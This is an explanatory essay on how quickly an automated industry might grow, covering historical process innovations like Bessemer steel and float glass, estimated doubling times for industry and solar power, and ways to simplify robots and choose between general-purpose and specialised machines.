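Bessemer sold £27,000 of licences within a month of announcing the process in August 1856, but the licensees' trials then failed. Ordinary British pig iron contained phosphorus, which the process did not remove and which made the metal brittle. Bessemer had avoided the problem by luck. He had used the iron a London foundry supplied, and did not suspect that iron from elsewhere would behave differently.

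Bessemer then spent about 18 months on mostly unsuccessful experiments. A new apparatus could take several weeks to build, and the first hour of testing often ruled it out. At three weeks each, he could have made only about 26 attempts in that time. He succeeded when he received Swedish pig iron almost free of phosphorus, which made good steel straight away.

Most of this delay looks avoidable. Chemical analysis of several British irons would have revealed the difference before Bessemer sold any licences, and he could have tested Swedish iron before trying to purify British iron. He solved a similar puzzle in Cumberland, where ironworks had very pure ore but made pig iron that contained phosphorus, by visiting once and asking some questions. In *Bessemer Steel and Colonel Eardley Wilmot*, a chapter of his autobiography, he describes asking what a heap of slag was for. The manager explained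 that the works added it to their own furnaces, and that it came from furnaces in Staffordshire, where it had been used to refine impure iron.

Bessemer told these stories himself, and he had a reputation to defend. For example, his autobiography says that the Swedish iron needed no manganese, while Kiel University's *Making Steel after 1870* says that making steel with the right amount of carbon depended on a manganese alloy for which Robert Mushet held patents.

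Finding a way to remove phosphorus took much longer, and reasoning alone probably would not have been enough. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a civil servant, and Percy Gilchrist, a chemist, announced a solution in 1878. They added lime, which captured the phosphorus in the slag, and lined the converter with bricks that lime would not attack. A chemist with a better theory could have suggested lime in 1856. But the bricks also had to survive molten steel, and the pair tested many materials over several years before settling on dolomite, a common rock. They heated it, ground it up and mixed it with tar.

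Other delays were commercial. After the early failures, no British ironmaster would adopt the process, even though workers at a Manchester engineering firm had used Bessemer's steel for two months without noticing that it was new. Sheffield's large steelmakers would take a licence only if they got a monopoly. Bessemer built a steelworks in Sheffield in under a year and undercut them by £10 to £15 a ton. Bishop reports that by 1870 the process supplied at least half of US steel. According to Kiel University, Bessemer's process and Thomas's version of it did not overtake puddling worldwide until about 1892.

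Float glass depended much more on full-scale trials. Pilkington's *Invention of Float Glass* says that experiments began in December 1952 and soon produced a flat but imperfect piece of glass. The hard part was making high-quality glass continuously, and everything the process made before 1959 had flaws. Pilkington announced its success that year, but says the process did not become consistently reliable and profitable until 1962–63.

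A small experiment can show that glass will lie flat on molten tin, but not what happens to it after weeks of continuous running. Better calculations might have reduced the trials needed or revealed the causes of some flaws sooner. It is hard to know how much of the ten years this would have saved, because the company's history doesn't break down the time by cause.

The trials were also less risky than their reputation suggests. The company's website puts research spending at £28 million, but the website Inventricity gives about £7 million, which fits Time's figure of $20 million at the exchange rate of the time. In *Innovation Investment*, Bricknell (2007) disputes the popular story that Pilkington risked the whole company on float glass. The first full-scale plant was approved at £225,000, in a year when profits were £6 million.

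### The missing failures

These six processes are well known because they worked. Inventricity reports that two Americans patented methods very similar to float glass in 1902 and 1905, but neither produced a workable process. Alastair Pilkington later said that knowing about those attempts might have put him off trying. Including such failures would lower the average gain and raise the average amount of work per success.

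The reported gains are also for the steps that improved most. Ford's eightfold saving applies to final assembly and excludes the work of making the parts. The early converter's speed is Bessemer's own claim. Kendrick's estimates cover all of US manufacturing, including companies whose new methods disappointed, so the 52% rise in output per unit of capital during the 1920s better indicates what a wave of new processes can do for industry as a whole. Even this figure probably overstates the typical gain, because David and Wright chose to study the decade for its unusual growth.

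## How fast could industry grow if it were redesigned for speed?

Companies choose their methods to suit the prices they face. Wages are high today, so factories buy expensive equipment to save labour, and interest rates are low, so they build that equipment to last for decades. Full automation would make labour cheap and interest rates high. Binder therefore thinks the methods of 2017 would suit a robot economy poorly, and expects growth to be considerably faster once they change.

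Later parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimate in two stages how much faster industry could grow if it were redesigned for speed. The first stage considers only current or past methods. Its central estimate is that industry could double every four to eight months, a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year. The second stage estimates how quickly new technology could expand the energy supply.

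### Changing methods without new technology

The first stage starts with industry growing at a rate of 0.68 a year, which doubles it every 12 months. This rate assumes that plants run round the clock, that robots and computing cost what is expected, and that builders spend no time on permits and build as fast as anyone has demonstrated.

The most certain gain comes from removing what industry provides for its human workers, which raises growth to 0.88 a year. Most of the saving comes from offices and shops, followed by the management and administrative services that coordinate staff. Factories would still need buildings, but not locker rooms or car parks, so the series cuts the cost of the buildings by 10%. It makes the same cut for vehicles with driver's cabs. It keeps part of the spending on lawyers and accountants because an automated company would still need audits and contracts. An economy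 that people still supervised closely would also need some of the offices.

Better management adds less. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 40 to 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. The series assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, the part that statistical studies link to management, research, computing and workers' education. Much of the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. Closing a third of the gap would raise output by about 12%, but the series assumes half of this improvement saves only labour, which robots have already made cheap.

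Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. A $1 million building that lasts 30 years loses about $33,000 of value a year through wear. At 5% interest, it also ties up money that could earn $50,000 a year. If industry grew at a rate of 100% a year, tying up that money would cost $1 million a year.

Suppose a flimsier building costs 10% less but lasts only 15 years. Wear rises to $60,000 a year, which is $27,000 more than before. At 5% interest, the lower price saves the owner only $5,000 a year in interest, so the sturdy building is the better choice. In the fast-growing economy, it saves $100,000 a year, which more than covers the extra wear.

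How far designers could take this depends on the equipment, since even a short-lived foundation has to carry its load and a short-lived power line its current. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate a limit for each type of capital, without measurements to base the estimates on. If every design reached its limit, this change alone would raise growth from 0.68 to nearly 0.85 a year, with about half the gain coming from buildings. Binder doubts that all the limits are achievable but considers a uniform 10% saving conservative.

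Factories could also replace specialised equipment with more labour. The series estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the human wages they replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies switch between labour and equipment. If it is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of labour leads companies to use about 0.5% more labour per unit of equipment. A fall to 8% of the old price would then lead them to use about 3.5 times as much labour per unit of equipment.

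The series calculates that half of all industries would cut the equipment they need per unit of output by more than 50%, and half would more than double their use of robots and computing. But the evidence on elasticity comes from small changes in wages, and nobody has seen how factories respond when labour becomes 92% cheaper. Binder warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously.

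Together, the four changes raise growth to 1.28 a year with moderate savings on equipment and 1.41 with the largest savings. Most of the increase beyond 0.88 therefore comes from changes Binder is much less sure about.

### Why older factories could copy themselves faster

If labour were free, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Over those 70 years, manufacturers mostly raised output per worker by adding machinery. Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery per ton of steel. The newer mill is cheaper to run while people do the work, but once robots do it, the older mill would be the better one to copy because it needs less machinery.

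The decline looks larger because this comparison starts from a high point. By Kendrick's estimates, US manufacturing output per unit of capital more than doubled between 1919 and 1948, so progress in manufacturing has not always required more capital per unit of output. The calculation also assumes that factories in every year had as much spare capacity as those of 2017. If factories in 1947 had less, it overstates how much more they could have produced.

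Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, seem to find the opposite. In preliminary work on key US sectors, they attribute productivity growth largely to capital becoming more productive. But they model how well machines perform particular tasks, while Binder counts all the capital that industry needs. Machines can get better at each task while factories buy many more of them to take over other tasks from people.

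To see what older methods could add, Binder treats the US economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, and it ships them to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. Each island has to make everything else using the methods of its own year, so an aluminium smelter on the 1972 island uses 1972 buildings and 1972 law firms. A computer then searches for the mix of methods that produces the fastest growth.

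Of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables, 97 make products comparable to those made in at least one earlier year. In the fastest mix, the oldest islands make many of the heavy industrial goods, and the 1987 island makes most of the machinery.

Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) tried a simpler version of this in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, using US tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947, simplified to nine industries. Taken separately, the four economies could multiply their output by between 1.92 and 2.39 in each period. When each industry could use the method from any of the four years, the figure rose to 3.09. The fastest-growing combination used 1919 methods for minerals, metals and fuel, and 1947 methods for transport.

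Hamburger and colleagues called their growth rates unreasonably high because the tables left out both labour and the stock of capital. For the same reason, these rates are not comparable with Binder's. Their other warning, which also applies to Binder's study, is that combining the years assumes a dollar's worth of buses from 1939 does the same job as a dollar's worth from 1947, and that the results are very sensitive to changes in quality or in how the tables classify goods.

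A computer searching for the cheapest methods will tend to pick ones whose costs the data understate. Giving it five years to choose from makes this more likely, so some of the apparent gain is probably error. Binder reduces the problem by separating goods measured in physical units, such as tons and kilowatt-hours, from goods that have changed more or are compared using inflation-adjusted prices.

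| Methods used | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods with automated labour | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and other provision for workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without provision for workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, without provision for workers, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

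The best-supported figures are 0.88 and 1.12, so the evidence is stronger for the slow end of Binder's range, a doubling in about eight months, than for the fast end. All the figures assume that owners reinvest everything.

### How much does energy limit growth?

These growth rates depend on fossil fuels, which could not support many doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

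If all industry ran on electricity from solar farms like today's, its growth rate would be 0.48 a year, down from 1.15 with the present energy supply. Its doubling time would rise from 7 months to 17. These figures leave out offices and don't account for construction lags.

The reason is that solar panels have a long energy payback time, which is payback time measured in energy alone:

energy payback time = energy needed to build the system / energy it delivers per day

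A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of 10 days. Energy production cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, because faster growth would require more energy for new panels than the existing panels produce. Here, it could grow by at most 10% a day, so doubling would take at least about seven days. For silicon panels in large solar farms, the payback time is about a year.

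A payback time gives an upper limit on growth, which can be far above the rate industry can reach. With the present energy supply, power plants could generate enough electricity in about a month to build copies of themselves, including the electricity their suppliers use. That alone would allow a growth rate of 12 per year, but the economy can grow only a tenth as fast because industry must also reproduce its steelworks and machine shops.

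That is why free energy would raise growth only to about 1.5 a year. It would help a solar-powered economy much more, presumably tripling its growth rate to about 1.5 as well, since the source of energy should hardly matter if energy is free. Faster energy production is therefore mainly a way to replace fossil fuels without slowing growth.

### A power system built to last one year

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on this. Designers can save much more energy by using less material.

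Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. If the number of panels doubled every few months, new panels would soon greatly outnumber old ones, so long lives would matter little. Binder's fast-copying solar design therefore gives every component a life of only a year. Claude helped work out the details, including versions with storage and long power lines.

The solar panel is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and steel staples hold it down. It contains two half-micrometre-thick layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light strongly. One layer absorbs visible light, and the other absorbs the infrared that passes through the first. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, including the staples.

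Making that square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, roughly half of it for the plastic. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Under the design's assumptions, the panel converts 25% of this to electricity and loses a fifth of that electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The panel therefore takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

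The rest of the system takes much longer. Copper cables collect the current, and converters raise the voltage so that thin wires can carry the power long distances. Carrying one kilowatt over 1,000 kilometres then requires about 3 kg of aluminium for the wires and 13 kg of steel for the towers.

Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Charging them turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust. They waste about 45% of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries waste only 10 to 15%. But lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage, and iron ore costs almost nothing. Without the iron-air batteries, the power line would also need 2.5 times as much wire, because it would have to carry the whole day's energy around noon.

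A solar grid with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. The panels account for just under 2 of those days, the batteries for 2, and the cables, converters and power line for the other 6.6. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, the total would be about 3 days.

### From payback to doubling

If the grid generated the energy used to make its parts in 10 days, it could double in a week, ignoring the energy needed to build the factories that make those parts. Including that energy makes doubling slower, particularly because most factories in a fast-growing industry are too new to have made many parts.

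In Binder's design, it takes 2.6 terajoules to build the electrolytic cell that makes aluminium for the power line, and 62 terajoules to make the aluminium it produces in a year. After 16 days, the energy used to make the aluminium equals the energy used to build the cell. If such cells are 16 days old on average, including the energy used to build them doubles the energy needed for the aluminium.

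When industry grows at rate g, the average age of its equipment is 1/g. Faster growth leaves less time to spread the cost of each factory, so the payback time gets longer:

payback time = T₀ + C · g

Here T₀ is what the payback time would be if factories took no energy to build, and C measures how much energy it takes to build them. Binder calculates C from 36 processes, from smelting copper to making transmission towers. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154, with the growth rate g measured per day. Setting g equal to 1 divided by the payback time gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, a payback time of 18.6 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

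Delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. They include a day or two to process materials and install equipment, and two to five weeks to build each factory.

| Design | Payback time, factories free | Shortest doubling time, with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
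| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that suppliers are next door to each other. If waiting and transport added 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be a month or less.

The table shows how fast the energy supply could grow if nothing else limited it, but the whole economy could not grow that fast. If free energy raised the highest first-stage growth rate, 1.84 a year, by the same 30% as it raises the rate of 1.15, industry would double in about three and a half months. That is a guess, because construction lags would reduce the gain.

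### Where the energy estimate is weakest

Nobody knows whether the panel would last a year outdoors, which is only a design target. Its efficiency is plausible, because the best laboratory cells of this type convert 28% of sunlight. The batteries' durability is also uncertain, because researchers have tested one of their catalysts for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would reduce the energy recovered from storage only slightly, from about 55% to 50%.

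If the grid doubled every 16 days, it would matter little if panels failed after three months, because only 2% of all those ever installed would be older than that. But if the rest of industry held the doubling time to six months, 71% would have failed, which would be a serious loss. Even if panels lasted a year, a quarter of those ever installed would have failed. A power system for that slower-growing economy would need to be somewhat sturdier than Binder's, with a longer payback time.

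The factory designs are also uncertain. Claude estimated the lightest plant that could carry out each process, and most of the main plants in these estimates are one to six times lighter than their nearest equivalents today. The trucks that make the final deliveries are 19 times lighter for the work they do, partly because they run day and night. Binder checked the result by giving every factory as much capital as its industry uses now, which raised the doubling time from 13 days to 32, not counting delays.

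Construction may be a bigger risk. Claude estimates that most factories would start work within three weeks, but Tesla's Shanghai plant took nearly six months, which was exceptionally quick. If every factory took six months, the doubling time in Binder's equation would rise from 16 days to about a month. With today's capital requirements as well, it would be roughly two months. Even then, energy could grow faster than the first stage allows for industry as a whole, so the main conclusion holds despite large errors in the design.

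Materials would become scarce sooner. The perovskite layers contain caesium and iodine, whose known reserves would run out at about 60 and 70 terawatts respectively. The world uses about 20 terawatts now, so both limits are less than two doublings away. Factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Tin and copper would last for several more doublings. But these totals cover only one set of panels, so a system that replaced its panels every year would also have to recycle the old ones.

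The largest gap in the analysis is complex goods. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep pace with the power system, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from physics alone. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and the first-stage calculations assume that AI could cut this to 30.

Binder argues that chips are a small part of physical capital, so industry could make up for slow production by building more chip plants. That works while growth is moderate. If industry doubles every six months and chips take 30 days to make, plants must start about 12% more chips each day than industry needs that day. If industry doubled every 16 days, plants would have to start nearly four times as many chips as industry needs that day, or about 50 times as many if production still took 90 days.

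## How could robots be made simpler and quicker to assemble?

Robots are complex and have long supply chains, which could slow an industrial explosion. Actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, make up roughly half the cost of a humanoid's parts. An actuator usually combines an electric motor, a bearing, a position sensor and a reducer, which is a set of gears that slows the motor down. Some actuators also use a screw to turn rotation into straight-line motion.

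An ordinary industrial arm has up to seven powered axes, while a humanoid can have more than 40 (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026, *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*). *Humanoid Robot BOM DD*, an investor report by jpstock-reports, lists 26 reducers, 14 screws, and at least 40 motors, 60 bearings, 50 position sensors and 30 force sensors in one humanoid.

### Where the cost lies

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for one humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, divided roughly as follows:

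| Component | Share of parts cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Precision gears and screws, with dozens of actuators per robot |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Force sensors need careful calibration |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | No standard, safety-certified controller |
| Frame | 5–10% | Complicated aluminium parts for knees and elbows |
| Battery | 5–10% | Few, because electric cars use similar cells |

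Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. The table includes hands mostly under actuators and sensors. Bezold and colleagues count hands separately and find that they cost more than any other component. The most sophisticated ones easily exceed $70,000. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands.

These costs are only a rough guide to how much machine time it takes to make a robot, because they reflect small production runs and the prices of hands include the supplier's profit. Mass production would remove some of the cost even without a simpler design.

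### Why reducers are hard to make

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer trades speed for torque. With a 100:1 reducer, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns the joint at 30, with 100 times the torque, minus losses to friction.

Many robot joints use a strain-wave reducer. An oval disc turns inside a thin steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the disc moves the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn.

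The teeth must fit closely because any slack between them, called backlash, lets the joint wobble. Robots in Life's *The Future* reports that strain-wave gears can keep backlash below one arc-minute, a sixtieth of a degree. At the end of a 70 cm arm, one arc-minute lets the hand move by 0.2 mm. Ten arc-minutes would let it move by 2 mm, which is too much for pushing a shaft into a close-fitting bearing.

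The cup also has to bend without cracking. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, it flexes 6,000 times a minute. Factories need special tools and measuring equipment to make these gears, and testing a new supplier's product takes a long time. Roller screws are similarly difficult to make, and Bezold and colleagues say a limited supply of high-precision grinding machines restricts production.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, are more optimistic about reducers. They note that reducer tolerances are measured in micrometres, compared with nanometres for computer chips, and that reducer factories don't need clean rooms.

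### Can better control replace precision?

A robot could use looser gears if it measured its own errors and corrected them. A second sensor on the joint, or a camera pointed at the hand, can detect slack in the gears that a sensor on the motor cannot. Correction works best for errors that change slowly. When the load on a joint reverses, the motor has to take up the slack before it can push again, and software can't control the joint until it does.

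Denain and Rivière say that software has often made up for limited hardware, citing the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. This is good evidence that robots can work with simpler hands, but weaker evidence that they can work with looser gears in their arms.

Bezold and colleagues found that cheap motors and reducers could move a demonstration robot but were not good enough for real work. High-quality ones cost up to ten times as much. In their tests of two-legged robots, actuators overheated, wasted energy and lost precision as they wore. Better control could correct some of the lost precision, and gentler movements would slow the wear but reduce how much work the robot does.

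A fast-growing industry could accept short-lived actuators, but even those would have to work accurately until it replaced them.

Engineers could also remove most of the gearing. A direct-drive motor turns the joint without gears, which eliminates backlash, but many joints need more torque than such motors can provide. Quasi-direct drive, a common compromise, combines a large motor with a low-ratio planetary reducer, in which several small gears circle a central one and share the load.

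Reducing the gearing requires a larger motor. If the reduction ratio falls from 100:1 to 10:1, the motor must produce ten times the torque to hold the same load. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would produce about 100 times as much heat. In practice, the motor would have to be much bigger, with more copper and magnets.

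Removing whole joints avoids this trade-off. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the blog evidenceengineering, reports that patents from the robot maker Figure AI describe using the hips to bend the trunk forward, which eliminates one actuator. The patents also describe building 42 actuators from seven basic designs, so many joints can share tools and parts. The number of joints already ranges from 23 in Unitree's G1 to 82 in XPENG's Iron.

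Replacing legs with wheels would save more, since two legs usually contain about a dozen heavily loaded joints. Wheels suit flat factory floors but not stairs or rough ground. Some robots would have to work on building sites, because construction is nearly a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

### Designing products for assembly

Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst developed the best-known method for removing unnecessary parts, called design for assembly. Boothroyd, in *Design for Assembly*, asks three questions about each part as it joins the product:

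- Does it move relative to all the parts already in place?
- Does it have to be a different material, for fundamental reasons?
- Does it have to be separate so that other parts can go in or come out?

If all three answers are no, the designer should try to merge the part with another or remove it. The questions are about what a redesign could achieve. Dewhurst and Meeker, in *DFMA*, describe a motor unit that slides along steel rails on brass bushings. The designers eliminated the bushings by making the whole base from nylon, which could slide directly on the rails. Many people miss this option and answer that the bushings have to be a different material from the other parts.

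The method also gives a score for assembly efficiency:

efficiency = 3 seconds × number of necessary parts / total assembly time

An ideal part takes roughly three seconds to add. An imaginary robot joint might have 30 parts that take eight seconds each to fit, counting the ready-made reducer as one part.

| | Original joint | Redesigned joint |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, cover, motor coils, rotor, reducer, position sensor, two bearings | 8 | 8 |
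| Bracket, spacer, cable clip, output plate | 4 | 0 |
| Screws | 18 | 4 |
| Total parts | 30 | 12 |
| Assembly time | 240 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Efficiency | 10% | 25% |

The first eight parts pass at least one test. For example, the rotor moves, and the cover must be separate so that the other parts can go in. The redesign moulds the bracket, spacer and clip into the housing, makes the output plate part of the reducer, and snaps the cover into place. Four screws remain because the reducer must withstand large forces. *DFA*, an MIT lecture (Whitney, 2004), gives typical values from 5% for poor designs to 30% for good ones.

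For a robot with 28 such joints, the redesign would save 67 minutes of assembly. Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour, so the time saved is worth about $34, around a thousandth of the cost of even a cheap humanoid's parts. Quicker assembly alone would therefore hardly make robots cheaper.

Removing parts saves more than assembly work, because factories no longer need to make, move and inspect those parts. Boothroyd estimated that a stainless-steel base bolted together from several machined pieces would cost $128.33, of which only $2.98 was for assembly. A single casting would cost $51.87, a saving of 60%, nearly all of it from materials and machining.

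Fewer parts also mean less factory equipment. In automatic assembly, each part needs its own feeder and workhead, according to Machine Design's *Design For Assembly*. Whitney quotes an informal estimate from Ford that each part in a product requires about 1,000 parts in manufacturing equipment. Even if the true figure is much lower, simplifying a robot would shrink the factory that has to be copied along with it.

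Redesign can even make automation unnecessary. For a small metal assembly with 24 parts, Boothroyd estimated that high-speed machines would cut assembly costs by 86% and that robots would cut them by 61%. Reducing the design to two parts cut manual assembly costs by 92%, so automation could save almost nothing more.

These were estimates for example designs, but real products have shown large gains too. Dewhurst and Meeker compare two computer printers. Epson's MX80 had 152 parts and subassemblies and took 1,866 seconds to assemble, while IBM's ProPrinter had 32 and took 170 seconds. The formula above gives efficiencies of about 7% for the MX80 and 51% for the ProPrinter. Across 119 published case studies, the number of parts fell by 54% on average and costs fell by half.

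Typical results are probably less impressive, since companies tend to publish their successes and Dewhurst's firm sells the method. The scores also depend on judgement. When Summers and Mocko (2012) had engineering students analyse the same clicker pen, their estimates of its assembly time ranged from 24 to 45 seconds.

### Building cars from larger pieces

Carmakers have applied the same idea on a larger scale with die casting, in which a machine forces molten metal into a reusable steel mould. *Tesla's Unboxed Process Is Live*, by the car accessories seller Basenor, reports that Tesla replaced 70 parts of the Model Y with one casting and made the assembly line 10% shorter.

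Tesla went further with the Cybercab, a driverless taxi. Tesla's "unboxed" process builds large sections of the car on separate lines and joins them at the end, instead of adding parts to a car body on one long line. Workers and robots can reach inside each section before the sections are joined, and many jobs can happen at once. The body panels are coloured plastic, so the factory doesn't need a traditional paint shop.

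TeslaMagz reports a target of one Cybercab every ten seconds or less, compared with about 34 seconds for a Model Y. Tesla also says its unboxed manufacturing process halves the size of the line, according to *Tesla shares first video of Cybercab's unboxed manufacturing process* (Alvarez, 2026). The smaller factory would probably shorten the doubling time more than the faster line would, because buildings and equipment take so long to reproduce.

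By late 2026, the process worked but had not been shown to run anywhere near its target speed. Basenor's *Inside Cybercab Production* cites outside tracking that put output at about 120 cars a day in mid-June, or one every 12 minutes if the line ran round the clock. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives an installed capacity of more than 125,000 a year, or about one every four minutes, but the company built only 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y that quarter.

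Production had only begun that spring, and Tesla named battery packs as the main limit on increasing its vehicle output, so the slow start doesn't show that the process has failed. The company put the Cybercab on sale in November for $29,990, with deliveries possible from December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). It also plans to stop making the Cybertruck in Texas by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs (Revell, 2026, *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year*).

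### What merging parts costs

A flaw anywhere in a large part can ruin the whole thing. Suppose a casting replaces 70 parts, and each of its 70 sections has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. The factory would have to scrap about 7% of castings, whereas it would throw away only 0.1% of separate parts. It could melt down the scrap and reuse the metal, but it would lose the machine time spent on those castings.

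Merging parts also makes repairs harder. A mechanic can replace a bent bracket, but damage to a casting may mean cutting out a section or replacing the whole piece. The University of Arkansas' *Design for Assembly Principles* notes that separate modules are easier to test and repair. A robot maker might therefore merge parts within each joint but keep the joints easy to swap.

Large, complicated parts also need moulds or dies, which take time to make. Whitney gives a statistical model for plastic moulds:

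weeks = 13 + 0.000055 × size in cubic centimetres + 0.007 × number of dimensions

The mould for a one-litre part with 200 dimensions would take about 14½ weeks to make, 13 of them fixed. Replacing ten moulded parts with one would save nine moulds but would not shorten the wait for the remaining one. If industry doubled every six months, it would grow by nearly half in those 14½ weeks. Whitney's lecture advises companies to avoid slow tooling when development time is critical, so robots whose designs change rapidly might keep some screws and brackets that a settled design would eliminate.

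Simplification can also make a product worse. In Whitney's example of a heavy-duty staple gun, design changes raised assembly efficiency from 17% to 25%, but reaching 30% meant risking some of the gun's function.

### How simple can a robot-building robot be?

Robots don't need to be as precise as the parts they assemble. Grinding machines can make a gear accurate to a few micrometres while the robot only loads the steel and removes the finished gear. Designers can also bevel the edges of holes so that parts slide into place, and have every part go in from above. Whitney describes the ideal product as one that a person could assemble with one hand, without sight or fine finger control.

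Simpler robots would be easier for simple robots to build. But the robots would also have to install cables, repair machines and build factories, and redesigning that work would take much longer than redesigning a joint. Denain and Rivière think logistics and light manufacturing can do without fully dexterous hands, but that does not cover many of the harder jobs.

Cheaper robots could also reduce growth if they worked more slowly. Since robots and computing act like about 7% of industry's capital, halving their cost would reduce the capital needed by about 3.5%. If the cheaper robots slowed the rest of the factory by more than that, growth would fall. Factories with enough space could add more robots to keep up, but if the robots cost half as much and worked half as fast, a factory would need twice as many and save nothing.

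## Should a self-expanding industry use general-purpose or specialised machines?

A self-expanding industry would probably need both, relying more on general-purpose machines while its designs keep changing and more on specialised ones as volumes grow. A press with dies shaped for one car door can stamp a door in seconds, but the dies become useless once the door's design changes. A robot arm or a lathe is slower at any single job but can switch to other jobs. An industry that uses general-purpose machines also needs fewer kinds of machine, which matters when it has to build all its own equipment.

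### When does a specialised machine pay?

Let F be the money lost when a product changes, and c the cost of making each unit. Making N units then costs F + cN. A dedicated line has a higher F and a lower c than a robot cell, so the two cost the same when:

N = (F_line − F_cell) / (c_cell − c_line)

A robot cell might cost $100 an hour to run and make 20 metal brackets an hour, or $5 each. The cell also makes other products, and each switch between products takes four hours, which costs $400. Over a batch of 400 brackets, that adds $1 to each one. Programming and testing for a new bracket costs $200,000, but the robots keep their value because they can do other work. A dedicated bracket line might cost $2 million and make brackets for $1 each, but it would be worthless once the design changed.

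With these invented prices, the break-even volume is $1.8 million divided by $5, or 360,000 brackets. If the robots could switch products instantly, it would rise to 450,000.

Cheap AI engineering could instead favour specialised machines. Most robotic assembly processes suit only one product, and engineers have to develop and debug each one separately (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). If AI made the cell's programming free and halved the price of the line, the break-even volume would fall to 200,000.

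### What fast growth changes

At a steady 100,000 brackets a year, the line takes 3.6 years to pay for itself. If production starts at that rate and doubles every six months, payback takes about 15 months.

But the money spent on the line could have bought other equipment, which would also double every six months. A saving made six months from now is therefore worth only half as much as one made today. Production doubles over the same six months, so the two effects cancel out and the line still takes 3.6 years to pay for itself.

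The robot cell also costs money to build. If it cost $600,000, that would add about $100 an hour to its running cost and raise the cost of each bracket from $6 to $12. The line would then pay for itself in about 20 months. At ten times the volume, it would take two months, if one line could make that many brackets.

Whether growth favours specialised machines therefore depends on how long each design lasts. Suppose engineers redesign the bracket once per doubling. With a fixed doubling time, factories make twice as many of each new design as of the one before. But in Forethought's fastest case, the doubling time halves with every doubling. Factories then make each new design twice as fast but for half as long, so the number made stays the same. In its middle case, where the doubling time halves every three doublings, the number rises by about 60% with each design.

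Designers could limit the loss from redesigns by building dedicated lines out of standard motors, frames and sensors, which other lines could reuse.

### Ford's six-month shutdown

Ford started in 1903 with two lathes, two drill presses and a few other basic tools. Assembly Magazine reports that the company had installed 15,000 specialised machine tools by 1914 and owned 45,000 machine tools, worth $45 million, when it replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927. Its factories and workers then stood idle for six months while it retooled, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant, Dearborn, Michigan*.

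The changeover cost $1 million a day in lost sales, according to WardsAuto. Over six months that is about $180 million, or four times the value of the tools, although the lost profit would have been smaller. In an industry that doubled every six months, factories that stopped for this long would miss a doubling.

*Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* sets out a general explanation, which Utterback developed with William Abernathy in the 1970s, of how production changes as a product matures. While a product is new, its design changes often. Companies make it with general-purpose equipment and skilled workers, and expand by adding more of the same equipment. Once one design becomes dominant, they compete on cost and invest in specialised, mostly automatic machines. The production steps then depend so closely on each other that even a minor change can mean altering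 several machines and the product itself. As a result, companies make smaller improvements, and some resist change until a rival product forces it on them.

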